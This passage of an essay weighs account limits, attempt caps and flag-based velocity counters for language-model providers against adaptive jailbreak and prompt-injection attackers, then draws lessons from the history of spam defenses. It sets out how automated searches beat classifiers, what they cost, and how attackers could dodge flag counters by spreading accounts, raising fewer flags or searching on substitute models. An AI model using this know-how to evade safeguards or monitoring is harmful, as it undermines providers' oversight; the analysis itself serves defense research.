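A length cap mainly encourages attackers to change method, because it blocks long prompts but allows short ones. British fraudsters changed method in this way when they began buying goods without the physical card. The cap gives attackers little reason to open another account, since the same limit would apply there.

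Per-account limits encourage attackers to open more accounts. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes campaigns by three Chinese AI developers to train their own models on Claude's answers. The developers held over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, and the services that sold them access replaced accounts as Anthropic banned them. One service's network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once. The campaigns averaged about 670 exchanges per account, so with a cap of fifty exchanges they would have required 320,000 accounts. Rate limits and velocity counters create the same incentive, and attackers can also get around them by waiting.

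MITRE's *Brute Force* (2020), part of a catalogue of hacking techniques, describes attackers who guess passwords slowly to stay below the threshold that would raise an alarm. Attackers in the Quad7 campaign made a single sign-in attempt in 24 hours. The Russian group APT28 made about four attempts per hour on each account for days or weeks. A cap on the number of attempts would defeat this tactic.

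Account lockouts also led password guessers to try one common password on many accounts instead of many passwords on one, so that no single account records enough failures to lock. A language-model provider that capped repeated tries at the same request would encourage something similar. The attacker could try each of a hundred harmful requests once and keep whatever worked. That would suit someone collecting material to sell, but not someone who needs the answer to a particular question.

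Any strict control can drive attackers to another provider. Böhme and Moore describe how operators of botnets (networks of hijacked computers) concentrate on the most careless internet providers and move on when one cleans up or shuts down. Jailbreak prices differ enough between models to make a similar move attractive, if the model that is easier to jailbreak is good enough for the attacker's purpose.

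### Twelve defenses against adaptive attackers

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025; presented at USENIX Security 2026) tested twelve published defenses for language models against attackers who adapt to them. Most of the papers that introduced these defenses had reported attack success rates near zero.

Three of the defenses add protective wording to the prompt, three train the model on examples of attacks, and four use a separate classifier as a filter. The other two rely on a secret, such as a key that the model must repeat to show that it hasn't been diverted from its task. Only two of the twelve target jailbreaks. The rest target prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads for someone else, such as an email.

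All the attacks repeat the same cycle of proposing an input, scoring the result and keeping the best candidates. Gradient attacks use the model's internal calculations to decide what to change. Reinforcement learning trains an attacking model to produce inputs that score well, and in this study it ran for 32 sessions of five rounds per case. Search attacks use a language model to improve on earlier attempts, with up to 800 queries to the target. The fourth method was a competition with more than 500 human participants and $20,000 in prizes.

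The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defenses. PIGuard, one of the filters, did better than most, but the search attack still succeeded 71% of the time when PIGuard protected Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Success also depended on the model. Against OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini, the search attack succeeded at most 81% of the time under any defense, and only 75% of the time with no defense.

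The results for MELON, one of the defenses that depend on secrecy, suggest that attackers benefit from knowing the rules. The search attack succeeded 76% of the time without any information about MELON and 95% of the time when the attacker knew exactly how it worked. Providers therefore have some reason to keep their thresholds vague, although MELON failed in most cases even when the attacker knew nothing about it.

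Human attackers did best. At least one person succeeded in each of the 29 scenarios that both humans and the search attack attempted, while the search succeeded in 69% of them. This comparison favours the humans, because hundreds of people could try each scenario and the search had one run. Three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75%, and the other two did worse than the search.

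### What this implies for structural controls

None of the twelve defenses limits accounts or attempts. Nasr and colleagues tested whether a defense could be broken, not how hard it was to break, and gave the attacker ample computing power. The search attacks on filters even used the filter's confidence scores, which a provider would not normally show users. The researchers also left out defenses in which the model plans its actions before it reads untrusted material, because the attack would almost always fail in the scenarios they had chosen. Applying the results to structural controls is therefore an inference. It is reasonable to infer that attackers will adapt to a limit, but the results do not show how much effort or money that would take.

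Classical computer security measures the difficulty of an attack by the work factor, the computational effort needed to breach a system. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) points out that safety tests of language models usually have no equivalent. Nasr and colleagues' figures allow a rough estimate for PIGuard. Without a defense, the median successful attack on Gemini 2.5 Pro took 13 queries, and all attacks succeeded. With PIGuard, the median rose to 46 and 29% of attacks failed. If successes take about the median number of queries and the attacker abandons a target after 200, the average number of queries per success rises from 13 to about 130.

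A tenfold increase is substantial, but at one cent per query it only raises the cost from 13 cents to $1.30. PIGuard also hurt legitimate users by cutting the share of ordinary tasks that Gemini completed from 75% to about 39%, a loss few companies would accept.

A cap on attempts would limit the queries these attacks depend on. When Nasr and colleagues ran the search with Gemini 2.5 Pro, the median successful attack took fewer than fifty queries on every defense, so a cap of fifty would have failed to stop at least half of the successful attacks. With GPT-5 Mini, the median was above fifty for five of the seven defenses, and the same cap would have stopped most of the successful attacks on those five unless the attacker opened another account.

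The human competition suggests that attempt caps and content safeguards can strengthen each other. In one MELON challenge, 11.1% of submissions succeeded against an undefended Gemini 2.5 Pro with extended thinking, compared with 0.4% against the defended version. If each attempt succeeded independently at those rates, fifty attempts would give a 99.7% chance of at least one success against the undefended version and an 18% chance against the defended one. A cap of fifty attempts would therefore be almost useless without MELON but quite effective with it. This is limited evidence because it comes from one challenge, and in several others participants did better against the defended version, perhaps because different people took part or because they had learned from earlier attempts.

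### Can everyone use the best attack?

Supporters of limits can reply that most attackers are not teams of leading researchers. Nasr and colleagues say that filters can block some unsophisticated or opportunistic attacks, and recommend using filters as one part of a broader defense. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* also argues that mass attacks have to be profitable on average, so one easy way in may not be enough to make them worthwhile.

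Sceptics answer that only one skilled team has to find a method, and everyone else can copy it. Copying has become much easier. In *Jailbreak Foundry*, Fang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) used AI agents to turn 30 published jailbreaks into working code, in an average of 28 minutes each. For eight of these, the agents had only the text of the paper. The average success rate was within 0.3 percentage points of the average in the original papers, although individual results were up to 20 points higher or 16 points lower. A novice would not need to understand a jailbreak to use code like this.

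Limits can still constrain attackers who copy a method. A method that needs a long prompt still fails under a length cap, and one that needs a hundred tries per answer uses up two accounts each time if each account allows fifty tries. Nasr and colleagues' search attack has to run again for every new task, so anyone who copied it would need dozens of queries each time. The sceptics' argument is much stronger for a short prompt that works on the first try, because only a content safeguard can stop the people who copy it.

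## The case that limits work by exposing attackers

Anyone can copy a short prompt that works on the first try, but finding one usually takes many failed attempts. Supporters of the third view think providers should count those failures. Queries cost attackers almost nothing, but each blocked request gives the provider some evidence of what the attacker is doing. Suspending attackers after enough blocked requests can therefore make a jailbreak hard to find.

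### Why a search leaves a trail

An attacker has to learn how to get past a classifier by trial and error. Commercial systems reveal little about how a classifier reaches its decisions, so the attacker may know only whether it blocked each request. If it blocks all of them, the attacker cannot tell which changes to a prompt are helping. The most informative requests are those the classifier might either block or allow, and many of these will be flagged.

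Research on image classifiers gives an idea of how many of an attacker's queries get flagged. *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs* (Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr, 2023) examined five attacks that alter a picture until a classifier mislabels it. The classifier flagged between 50% and 84% of the attacks' queries.

A velocity counter on flags can be much stricter than a limit on requests, because most customers send many requests and raise few flags. Debenedetti and colleagues give the example of Facebook, which let users put a thousand photos in an album but restricted an account for a day after seven violations of its rules. They estimate that under such policies an attacker could send at least 1,000 to 10,000 times as many unflagged queries as flagged ones from a single account.

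The count does not have to depend on what a request means. In *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019) proposed comparing each image with the account's other recent images and closing the account if too many were nearly alike. They judged the defense by how many accounts an attacker would lose before succeeding. Two standard attacks averaged 288 and 6,377 detections per success. The most effective attack they designed to evade the defense still triggered 97.

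### An automated search for $330

In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, reported in *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* that an automated search had found universal jailbreaks against two of the strongest classifier systems in use. Each query cost a twentieth of a cent or less. The search took about $330 and 660,000 queries for Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, and about $210 and 800,000 queries for the classifier that screens prompts to OpenAI's GPT-5.

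People had found Anthropic's system much harder to break. Red-teamers spent about 3,700 hours on an earlier version, for rewards of up to $15,000, and found one universal jailbreak in more than 300,000 conversations. Their search was almost as conspicuous as the automated one, even though it was spread over many participants.

A rate limit loose enough for business customers would barely have slowed the automated search. One account can send the search's 660,000 queries in under three hours at 4,000 requests a minute, but would need 36 years at fifty a day.

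The $330 leaves out most of the work a real attacker would have to do. *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues, 2026), the full paper on the search, reports that developing it took months. A researcher at a leading company then needed several weeks to reproduce it, even with the Institute's help. The search also dealt only with the classifiers. To get past the models' own refusals, Davies and colleagues used a simple jailbreak that people had already found.

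The accounts the researchers used against GPT-5 were also exempt from bans. They write that repeated flags would probably have gotten standard accounts banned. The published price is therefore a good estimate of the cost of the queries, but not of the whole search for an attacker whose accounts the provider could close.

Both companies developed measures against this particular attack after UK AISI shared its results. But UK AISI doubts that better classifiers alone will be enough, because the method is a general way of finding weaknesses, not a single flaw that a company can patch. It recommends "batch-level" monitoring, which looks for suspicious patterns across many requests. Davies and colleagues give the example of banning accounts that are repeatedly flagged, so a velocity counter is a simple version of what they recommend.

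### From flags to accounts

To turn flags into money, Debenedetti and colleagues write the cost of an attack as

total queries × price per query + flagged queries × price per flag.

If a provider suspends accounts after a fixed number of flags, the price per flag is the price of an account divided by that number. The added cost of a search is then

(flags raised ÷ flags allowed per account) × price of an account.

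Suppose the classifier flags half of the 660,000 queries, a rate at the low end of those for image attacks. The search then raises 330,000 flags. The table shows the added cost at three invented account prices if the attacker replaces every suspended account.

| Suspension after | Accounts needed | At $0.10 each | At $1 each | At $10 each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 flags | 16,500 | $1,650 | $16,500 | $165,000 |
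| 1,000 flags | 330 | $33 | $330 | $3,300 |

If accounts cost $1, the strict threshold makes the search about 51 times as expensive, while the loose one doubles its cost. Doubling the price of a query would add only $330 to the search under either threshold, and every customer would pay the higher price. The cost of the search therefore depends mainly on the threshold and the price of an account.

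If the provider changed the classifier every month and the attacker had to run an equally hard search each time, the strict threshold would cost the attacker about $198,000 a year at $1 per account. The attacker would mostly not have to repeat the weeks of skilled work needed to build the search.

### Can the attacker raise fewer flags?

An attacker who is penalized for flags will try to avoid them. Debenedetti and colleagues redesigned several image attacks to raise fewer flags, usually by making more use of queries that the classifier would allow. Against a commercial detector of sexual images, their version needed 311 queries and raised 79 flags, while the original needed 225 and raised 172. If a provider closed accounts after seven violations, the attacker would need 12 accounts instead of 25.

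If the same trade were possible in the $330 search, the strict threshold would add about $7,600 instead of $16,500, and the extra queries would cost only about $126. But for another type of image attack, cutting flags by less than half took at least 350 times as many queries. At a twentieth of a cent per query, that would cost the attacker far more than it saved.

How hard an attacker will try to avoid flags depends on how many the provider allows before suspending an account. If an account costs $1 and the provider suspends it after 20 flags, each flag costs the attacker five cents, as much as a hundred queries. If the provider allows 1,000 flags, each one costs only as much as two queries, so it is rarely worth avoiding. A strict threshold therefore encourages attackers to send more requests that look harmless, and a rate limit slows those requests.

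An expert may also need far fewer attempts than an automated search. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), reports that UK AISI found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 within six hours. Anthropic's red-teamers, testing a newer version of its defenses, made about 116 attempts an hour and found no universal jailbreak in 198,000 attempts. One person working at that pace for six hours would make about 700 attempts. If the classifier flagged half of them, the attacker would need 18 accounts under the strict threshold and would never reach the loose one. However, automated tools could send more than a million queries in six hours, so an attack that succeeds quickly may still trigger many flags.

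### What happens at the threshold

A suspension is useful only if it comes before the search ends. According to OpenAI's *Safety checks*, a business customer whose requests to GPT-5 repeatedly reach a high-risk level gets an error and a warning email. If the requests continue, usually for seven days, the customer loses access. A search that takes three hours could be over long before then, unless the errors interrupt it. OpenAI can act sooner against individual users, blocking them completely if it is highly confident that they have broken its rules. According to its *Cybersecurity checks*, OpenAI can also temporarily withdraw access to its models with the strongest hacking abilities once suspicious activity passes set thresholds.

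The consequence can also be closer scrutiny. In June 2026, OpenAI described a velocity counter that could trigger extra checks on everything an account sent to certain models if the account had recently made many risky requests about biology or cybersecurity. The checks were temporary, but new risky requests could extend them. By July, OpenAI's *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests* no longer mentioned this trigger. For an attacker running a search, extra checks could mean slower answers and more failures. They would also inconvenience a legitimate researcher, but less than losing the account would.

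An attacker who is banned immediately learns which request triggered the ban. Chen and colleagues therefore suggest waiting for a varying number of further queries before closing an account. In one version, the attacker gets up to 10% more queries per account, so the best attack against their defense needs about 88 accounts instead of 97. However, the attacker learns less about how to avoid detection next time.

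Another option is to deny attackers useful feedback. *Blacklight* (2020), a defense for image classifiers, rejects every query that appears to belong to an attack, which can make the attacker's search very slow if it catches most of them. It does not rely on bans, because a banned attacker can switch accounts and continue. A language-model provider could similarly refuse everything from a suspicious account for a while, including harmless requests, so that a refusal would no longer show whether the classifier had caught a particular prompt.

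### Would anyone notice the search?

Losing thousands of accounts costs an attacker money, but the bans alone do not reveal that one person is behind them. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* lists 11.4 million banned accounts for all violations in the first half of 2026, or about 63,000 a day. The 16,500 accounts in the illustration would be roughly a quarter of one day's bans, and the provider might not realise that they belonged to the same search.

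Similarities between requests could link an attacker's accounts. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, built a monitor that groups related requests from different accounts and adds up how suspicious they are. If the total is high enough, a language model reviews the group. Six testers then attacked successive versions of the monitor for two months, using 1,159 user IDs. Brown and colleagues had designed it to catch people who divide a harmful task among several accounts, but it also caught ordinary jailbreak attempts because the testers reused variants of an attack after switching IDs. The monitor flagged harmful requests more often as related activity built up across sessions.

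This would let the provider count flags across a whole search, so that buying another account would not reset the total. It is more ambitious than a per-account counter, but it can raise false alarms, and attackers can disguise their requests to avoid it.

### Searching on another model

An attacker could avoid all of these counters by searching for a jailbreak on a substitute model on their own computer and sending the provider only the finished jailbreak. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their defense cannot detect this. In their tests, pictures prepared on a substitute fooled an ordinary classifier 59–74% of the time, depending on the method. After training to resist such attacks, the classifier mislabelled 14–16% of them, about its error rate on unaltered pictures.

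Jailbreaks prepared in this way have had less success against the best-defended language models. Davies and colleagues knew of no attack developed on a substitute that had produced a universal jailbreak against either system they tested. The attacker could try to make the substitute more like the real classifier by training it on the classifier's decisions. But Debenedetti and colleagues point out that this requires examples of what the classifier blocks. Collecting those examples would also raise flags. Chen and colleagues tried a mixed approach, sending some queries to the real classifier and doing the rest of the work on a substitute. It still triggered 82 detections and succeeded only 14% of the time.

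The objection is much stronger if a provider uses a classifier that anyone can download. The attacker can then search on an exact copy, and the provider will have no failures to count. Providers who want to rely on velocity counters therefore have a reason to keep their classifiers private.

### Using a finished jailbreak

Once a jailbreak works reliably, it produces few failures to count. If the classifier no longer recognises the requests as harmful, even a threshold of one flag will not stop people from using the jailbreak.

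Even so, some finished jailbreaks still trigger flags. The Institute's jailbreak for GPT-5 scored an average of 75.6% on questions about biological misuse, counting only attempts that produced an answer. The average rose to 94.3% when Davies and colleagues took the best of up to fifty attempts at each question. If an attacker made all fifty attempts and the classifier flagged half of them, a single question would raise 25 flags, enough for a suspension under the strict threshold. Replacing the account would cost only a dollar in the illustration, but the flags might help the provider find the jailbreak.

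### When the flags are missing

A velocity counter depends on the quality of the classifier that supplies its flags. The Institute's search is a favourable case for the defender because the attacker is trying to beat the same classifier that the provider uses for counting, so every block that helps the attacker learn can also add to the count. But someone trying to overcome a model's refusal training might fail hundreds of times without triggering a classifier, and the counter would miss those failures unless the provider also counted refusals.

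Counting similar requests, as Chen and colleagues do with pictures, reduces this dependence on the classifier, but it also catches some innocent users. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality and Robust Similarity* (2026) gives the example of stills from a security camera, which are naturally almost identical. Many businesses likewise send a language model thousands of prompts that differ only in a name or a number.

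A provider's mistake can also cause flags to go missing. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) describes such a failure, which Anthropic disclosed in August. For eleven months, an internal setting turned off the blocking classifiers for about 50,000 people who were giving feedback on Anthropic's models, most of whom could hold open-ended conversations. The setting also turned off logging, so no flag from their 133 million exchanges reached a reviewer. Anthropic later used Claude Sonnet 5 to check everything people had typed in those exchanges. The model rated 1,197 transcripts as high risk, almost all from Anthropic's own teams or planned red-teaming. Staff read the remaining 62 and a sample of the red-teaming transcripts, and found no clearly concerning misuse.

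## What email spam showed about pricing and limiting senders

A provider that can't reliably flag abuse could still impose the same small burden on every request, hoping that abusers send far more requests than anyone else. Email engineers have argued about this idea since 1992, and the fight against spam is its longest test. The burden has to be large enough to make spam unprofitable but small enough for everyone else to ignore.

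### Paying with computing time

Dwork and Naor proposed in *Pricing via Processing or Combatting Junk Mail* (1992) that senders spend computing time on each message instead of money. They did not want a note between friends to cost as much as a stamp. Under their scheme, the sender's computer calculates a "pricing function" of the message, the time and the recipient's address, and attaches the result. The recipient's mail program checks the result and discards the message if it is wrong.

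A pricing function has to be moderately hard to calculate but easy to check. Dwork and Naor give the example of ten seconds to calculate and a hundredth of a second to check. The work per message must also stay about the same however many messages are sent. Their simplest candidate is a square root modulo a large prime number *p*. Given a number *x*, the sender looks for a *y* whose square leaves the remainder *x* when divided by *p*. Checking an answer takes one multiplication, whereas finding it takes about a thousand by any known method if *p* is 1,024 bits long.

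The 1992 proposal made exceptions for some senders. The organisers of a conference could pay an authority to use a secret shortcut to the calculation, and users could keep a list of frequent correspondents whose messages needed no calculation.

Hashcash, which Adam Back invented independently in 1997, needs no authority. It uses a hash function, which turns any text into a string of bits that looks random. The sender hashes the recipient's address, the time and an arbitrary number, changing the number until the hash begins with *n* zeros. That takes 2ⁿ tries on average, or about a million if *n* is 20, but the recipient can check the answer almost instantly. Such schemes are called proof-of-work.

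### How high would the price have to be?

Laurie and Clayton (2004), in *"Proof-of-Work" Proves Not to Work*, tried to work out how hard the puzzle should be in a scheme that requires senders to solve one for every email. Their September 2004 version, which corrects an error in the original, first estimates legitimate use. People were sending about 72 billion emails a day, of which 65% were spam. That left 25 billion legitimate emails, or about 100 for each of the 260 million computers on the internet. About 40% of these came from mailing lists, which the scheme would have to exempt, so the average computer needed to send about 60 a day.

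Laurie and Clayton then considered a spammer who buys computers. Each one costs about a dollar a day to own and run, and the spammer wants to make a dollar a day in profit from it. At the going rate of 0.005 cents per email, the computer has to send 40,000 emails a day. There are 86,400 seconds in a day, so a puzzle that takes 2.2 seconds per email would be enough to prevent that profit.

But if spam became scarcer, spammers could charge more for it. Laurie and Clayton put the response rate at 0.003%, or one sale per 33,000 emails. If the price went back up to 0.1 cents per email, an advertiser would pay $33 per sale. Some could afford that, since a mortgage lead was worth $50 and one company charged $59.95 for fake medicines that cost $2.50 to make. At 0.1 cents per email, a spammer could earn two dollars a day from a computer by sending only 2,000 emails. Each puzzle would have to take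 43.2 seconds to prevent this.

Spammers would buy fast machines, while other people would use whatever they had. Even with the best puzzles then available, the slowest computers took about four times as long as the fastest. A limit of 2,000 emails a day for the fastest computers would therefore leave the owner of a slow one with about 500, only eight times the average of 60.

Spammers could also use hijacked computers instead of buying their own. A single virus, MyDoom, had infected between half a million and three million machines in early 2004. Outsiders complain about a hijacked computer that sends spam, but they would find it almost impossible to notice one that only solves puzzles in the background. Laurie and Clayton assumed that spammers controlled a million such machines, and calculated that reducing spam to 1% of the volume of legitimate email would require limiting each machine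 to 250 emails per day, or 346 seconds per puzzle. An average computer would then spend almost six hours a day solving puzzles for its owner's 60 emails.

Many senders are far from average. Laurie and Clayton counted the emails that about 50,000 customers of a British internet provider sent on one weekday. A limit of 60 that day would not have affected the 93.5% who sent fewer, but a few customers sent hundreds.

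| | Spammer buys computers | Spammer hijacks a million computers |
|---|---|---|
| Time per puzzle | 43.2 seconds | 346 seconds |
| Spammer's limit per computer | 2,000 a day | 250 a day |
| Ordinary user's limit, as a multiple of average use | 8 | 4 |
| Legitimate customers over that limit | 0.62% | 1.56% |

The problem is worse over shorter periods. A spammer's machine can solve puzzles all night, but many people at the time turned on their computers just before sending their email. A limit of 250 messages a day averages about 11 an hour, and Laurie and Clayton's July slides show that 13% of customers sent more than that in an hour. These customers can't solve Hashcash puzzles in advance, because each puzzle includes the recipient's address and the time. Anthropic's token bucket works better for people who send in bursts, because it lets them save up unused requests.

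Laurie and Clayton concluded that no single difficulty setting for proof-of-work would succeed. They wrote that proof-of-work would be plausible only if the amounts of work spammers and legitimate senders can do differed by many orders of magnitude, rather than by a factor of four or eight. To cut spam to 0.1% of legitimate email, each hijacked machine would have to be limited to 25 messages a day, less than the average person's computer already sent.

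### Different prices for different senders

Back (2004), in *Re: 3. Proof-of-work analysis*, replied that much email is between people who already know each other. If senders had to solve a puzzle only the first time they wrote to someone, they could tolerate a much harder one. This resembles Dwork and Naor's list of frequent correspondents.

Back also pointed out problems with requiring proof-of-work only for introductions. If one message were enough to exempt all later ones, spammers could do the work once and then send as many as they liked, so the recipient should have to do something first, such as reply. Online shops would still suffer because they legitimately write to many new people. Spam would probably also continue in a more targeted form, since advertisers already pay for printing and postage to send paper junk mail. Laurie (2004), in *3. Proof-of-work analysis*, answered that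 he and Clayton had wanted to test proof-of-work on its own. Limiting it to introductions might change the numbers, but would also add a lot of complexity.

*The Economics of Proof-of-Work* (Liu, 2007) proposed setting the difficulty of each sender's puzzle by reputation. New senders and recent spammers get a hard puzzle, which becomes easier after they have sent several legitimate emails. A single detected spam message makes it harder again for a while. In a simulation with a filter that detected 99% of spam and wrongly flagged 1% of legitimate email, spammers spent an average of 349 seconds per message and legitimate users 52 seconds. Legitimate users spent that long because each false alarm also made the puzzles harder for the emails that followed.

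If each email takes 52 seconds of computation, a computer that runs all day can send about 1,660 emails instead of 250. According to the July slides, only 0.13% of the British provider's customers sent more than 1,750 a day, so the reputation system would have spared most of the people whom a uniform computation requirement would have stopped.

However, Liu's scheme depends on a very good filter. Without any puzzles, a filter that blocked 99% of spam would have cut Laurie and Clayton's 47 billion spam messages a day to 470 million, or about 2% of legitimate email. The advantage of adding puzzles is that a false alarm delays a message instead of losing it. Liu's model also assumes that everyone on the internet adopts the scheme, which Liu recognises is unrealistic. A language-model provider, by contrast, can set a price for its own service without anyone else's agreement.

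### What a spammer earned

Laurie and Clayton had to take their response rate from a few newspaper reports. Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues (2008), in *Spamalytics*, measured one by infiltrating Storm, a large botnet. They ran eight of the relays that passed instructions from Storm's operators to the infected computers, and changed the links in some of the spam to point to their own copy of an online pharmacy. Visitors could fill a shopping basket, but the site showed an error message when they clicked to check out, and the researchers counted each such click as a sale.

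Over 26 days, the infected computers received orders to send 347.6 million pharmacy messages with the altered links. Receiving mail servers accepted about 24% of them. The site had 10,522 visitors, and 28 of them tried to buy something, or one for every 12.4 million messages. Their attempted purchases totaled $2,731.88. The researchers estimated that they had seen about 1.5% of Storm's activity, which would put the whole pharmacy campaign's revenue at about $7,000 a day.

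At the market price of a little under $80 per million messages, hiring someone else to send the 350 million spam messages would have cost over $25,000, far more than they earned. Storm kept sending pharmacy spam anyway, so Kanich and colleagues inferred that its operators were probably advertising on their own behalf. The researchers also suggested that profit margins might be thin enough to make spammers vulnerable to new defenses.

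That inference seems weaker for the operators than for their potential customers. Kanich and colleagues estimated that the campaign could earn the operators $1.75 million a year after they shared revenue with the pharmacy business. They put the cost of running the botnet at roughly that of employing two or three good programmers. On those figures, Storm could have stayed profitable despite a considerable increase in costs. But the revenue estimate rests on 28 attempted purchases that the researchers could not confirm, and they warn strongly against applying their rates elsewhere.

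Still, a puzzle's effect depends heavily on whether the spammer pays for the computers. Storm's pharmacy messages earned about 0.0008 cents each, less than a sixth of the price that Laurie and Clayton treated as barely profitable. A spammer who bought computers, at a cost of a dollar a day each, would have to send about 127,000 such messages a day from each one to break even. A one-second puzzle would make this impossible, but it would cost a botnet operator very little, because the victims would pay for the electricity and hardware.

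Content safeguards had already made spam less profitable. Fewer than seven in 100,000 of the pharmacy messages sent to the researchers' Gmail test accounts reached the inbox, and none of those sent to Hotmail did. When so few messages get through, any cost per message adds much more to the cost of a sale.

### Cruder limits on sending

Email operators never widely adopted proof-of-work, but they tried other limits that required little or no analysis of message content. One of the simplest is greylisting, in which a mail server returns a temporary error the first time it sees a particular combination of network address, sender and recipient. Ordinary mail servers try again later, but much of the software that sent spam did not. Harris (2003) announced the method in *New proposal for spam blocking* and described it as over 97% effective in testing and resistant to adaptation by spammers.

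Spammers can get past greylisting by retrying, but for years many did not. Levine, in *Greylisting Still Works*, found that about half of the computers that received a temporary error in one week never retried, and about two thirds over a year. In a later count on CircleID, 36% of 10,616 addresses never retried, and another 32% retried within a minute, too soon for Levine's server to accept the message. Some of these may have been legitimate senders with badly configured software. OpenBSD's *Effectiveness of Greylisting* reports that greylisting usually cut the connections that mail servers had to handle by 50 to 65%, at sites ranging from small ones to the University of Alberta.

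Retrying a delivery may have been difficult for a botnet. Storm's infected computers stayed connected to the researchers' relays for 40 minutes on average, and over 40% of them stayed for less than a minute, so retrying later would have been hard for many of them. A spammer with millions of other addresses also loses little by giving up on one.

Levine found little sign that greylisting also gave blacklists time to add spammers' addresses before they retried, as some people had expected. Only 89 of the 10,616 addresses were blacklisted between the first attempt and a successful retry. The delay was probably too short, since Levine's server required a wait of only one minute. Kanich and colleagues monitored a blacklist and found that Storm's computers not already on it took a median of an hour and a half to be added, if they were added at all.

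Many internet providers also block port 25, the network channel that mail servers use to receive messages from each other, so that home computers can't send email directly to other companies' mail servers. When Storm infected a computer, it checked whether this port was open. If the port was blocked, the computer sent no spam, but Storm's operators could still use the computer for other attacks, such as flooding a website with traffic.

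Spammers could still send email through the provider's own mail server, which accepts messages from its customers, but the provider could then count those messages. Laurie and Clayton report that hijacked computers at the British provider sent an average of 21,000 emails a day, which stands out when most customers send fewer than 60. The provider also used its records of outgoing email to work out that MyDoom had infected one customer in 85. Blocking the direct route therefore made something like a velocity counter more useful.

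According to Kanich and colleagues, blacklisting individual addresses pushed spammers to send their messages through other people's computers, which led to the large botnets of the 2000s. These botnets then supplied the stolen computing power that made proof-of-work unworkable.

### Disconnecting a botnet's servers

On 11 November 2008, two network companies imposed a much more drastic limit by cutting off McColo, a Californian hosting company. McColo's customers included the controllers of several large botnets, so hundreds of thousands of infected computers stopped receiving orders. Google's *2008: The year in spam* (2009) reports that spam fell by 70%. Spamhaus, which publishes blacklists, saw a decline of about 60%. It notes that other reports ranged from 5% to 90%, and that the low figures were probably measured after blacklists had already removed much of the spam.

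Clayton (2009), in *How much did shutting down McColo help?*, found that cruder defenses at a British provider became less useful after McColo was disconnected. Before then, the provider could reject as many as 900,000 emails on some days because the recipients did not exist. Afterwards the figure was about 50,000. Blacklists also caught much less, even allowing for the drop in spam. McColo's botnets had apparently been sending the spam that was easiest to stop, so the remaining spam required more work from content filters.

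The effect lasted about four months. Google (2009) found that spam had returned to its previous volume by the second half of March. Hines (2009), in *Google: Spam Keeps on Trucking*, quotes a Google employee who suggested that spammers were building more robust botnets that sent less spam, or running new ones well below full capacity to avoid attention. *Analyzing the aftermath of the McColo shutdown* (2009) found that the number of active spammers had fallen, although the total volume had recovered.

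Later disconnections had even less effect. Spam recovered in under a month after the hosting company 3FN went offline in 2009, and in two days after Real Host did, according to Google's *Q1'10 spam & virus trends from Postini* (2010). Spammers had presumably learned not to depend on one host. Defenders responded by targeting the botnets themselves.

### Making it hard to get paid

Spammers could quickly replace a hosting company or a web address, but not a bank. Most spam-advertised shops belonged to "affiliate programs", businesses that supplied the goods and processed the payments while independent spammers brought in customers for a commission. According to *Priceless* (McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues, 2012), researchers who bought goods from these shops and traced the payments for a study published in 2011 found that three banks handled the payments for over 95% of the spam-advertised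 goods in that study. A new web address cost a few dollars and took minutes to set up, while a program that lost its bank could spend weeks finding another and forfeit hundreds of thousands of dollars that the old bank had held back to cover refunds.

In the same year, Visa tightened its rules for online pharmacies and sellers of counterfeit goods, and brand owners began filing complaints based on test purchases. A test purchase revealed which bank had processed the payment, and the card network could then threaten that bank with fines. In almost every case, the merchant account disappeared within 30 days of the complaint. McCoy and colleagues kept placing orders with 40 affiliate programs to see what happened.

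After 48 accounts drew complaints and went out of use, the researchers' next purchase went through a different bank in 33 cases and the same bank in five. In the other ten, they could not complete another purchase. Purchases failed almost as often when an account went out of use without a complaint (18% of cases, compared with 21% after a complaint), but the program then stayed with the same bank 36% of the time. Complaints thus mostly forced programs to change banks, and the old bank could keep over a million dollars of a program's money.

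Counterfeit software was an exception. Brand owners went after every program that sold it and every new account those programs opened, so banks had little reason to accept them as customers. By late 2011, one participant in a Russian-language forum wrote that "The sun is setting on the OEM era", using the trade's name for counterfeit software. Two programs kept their banks by removing the products of the company that had complained.

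Pharmacies were harder to close, but a year after Visa's changes they had trouble keeping a reliable way to accept cards, as one program manager explained to puzzled spammers (Krebs on Security, 2012). Some programs began to phone new customers or demand photo identification to keep out investigators. This also drove away real buyers, and one spammer complained that only about 10% of orders went through. Other programs hid what they sold. In 2010, almost 90% of pharmacy payments carried the correct category code, but in the last two months of the study about 70% were coded as something else, such as groceries or cosmetics.

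By 2016, specialist middlemen were selling card processing designed to survive these complaints (McCoy, 2016). Two years later, researchers who traced such payments found that merchants and their middlemen were trying to detect and block test purchases. "Anything you try - they adapt to", McCoy says in Global Security Mag's *New York University Scientists Trace Cybercrime Banking Networks*. Payment pressure raised costs for longer than the McColo disconnection did, but only while someone kept making purchases and filing complaints.

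### Proof-of-work against web crawlers

Proof-of-work came back in 2025 as a defense against crawlers, programs that copy web pages, often to train AI models. Anubis, free software by Xe Iaso, makes a visitor's browser solve a puzzle much like Hashcash's before loading a site. When the free-software project GNOME installed it, an administrator reported that only 3% of 81,000 requests had passed the check in about two and a half hours.

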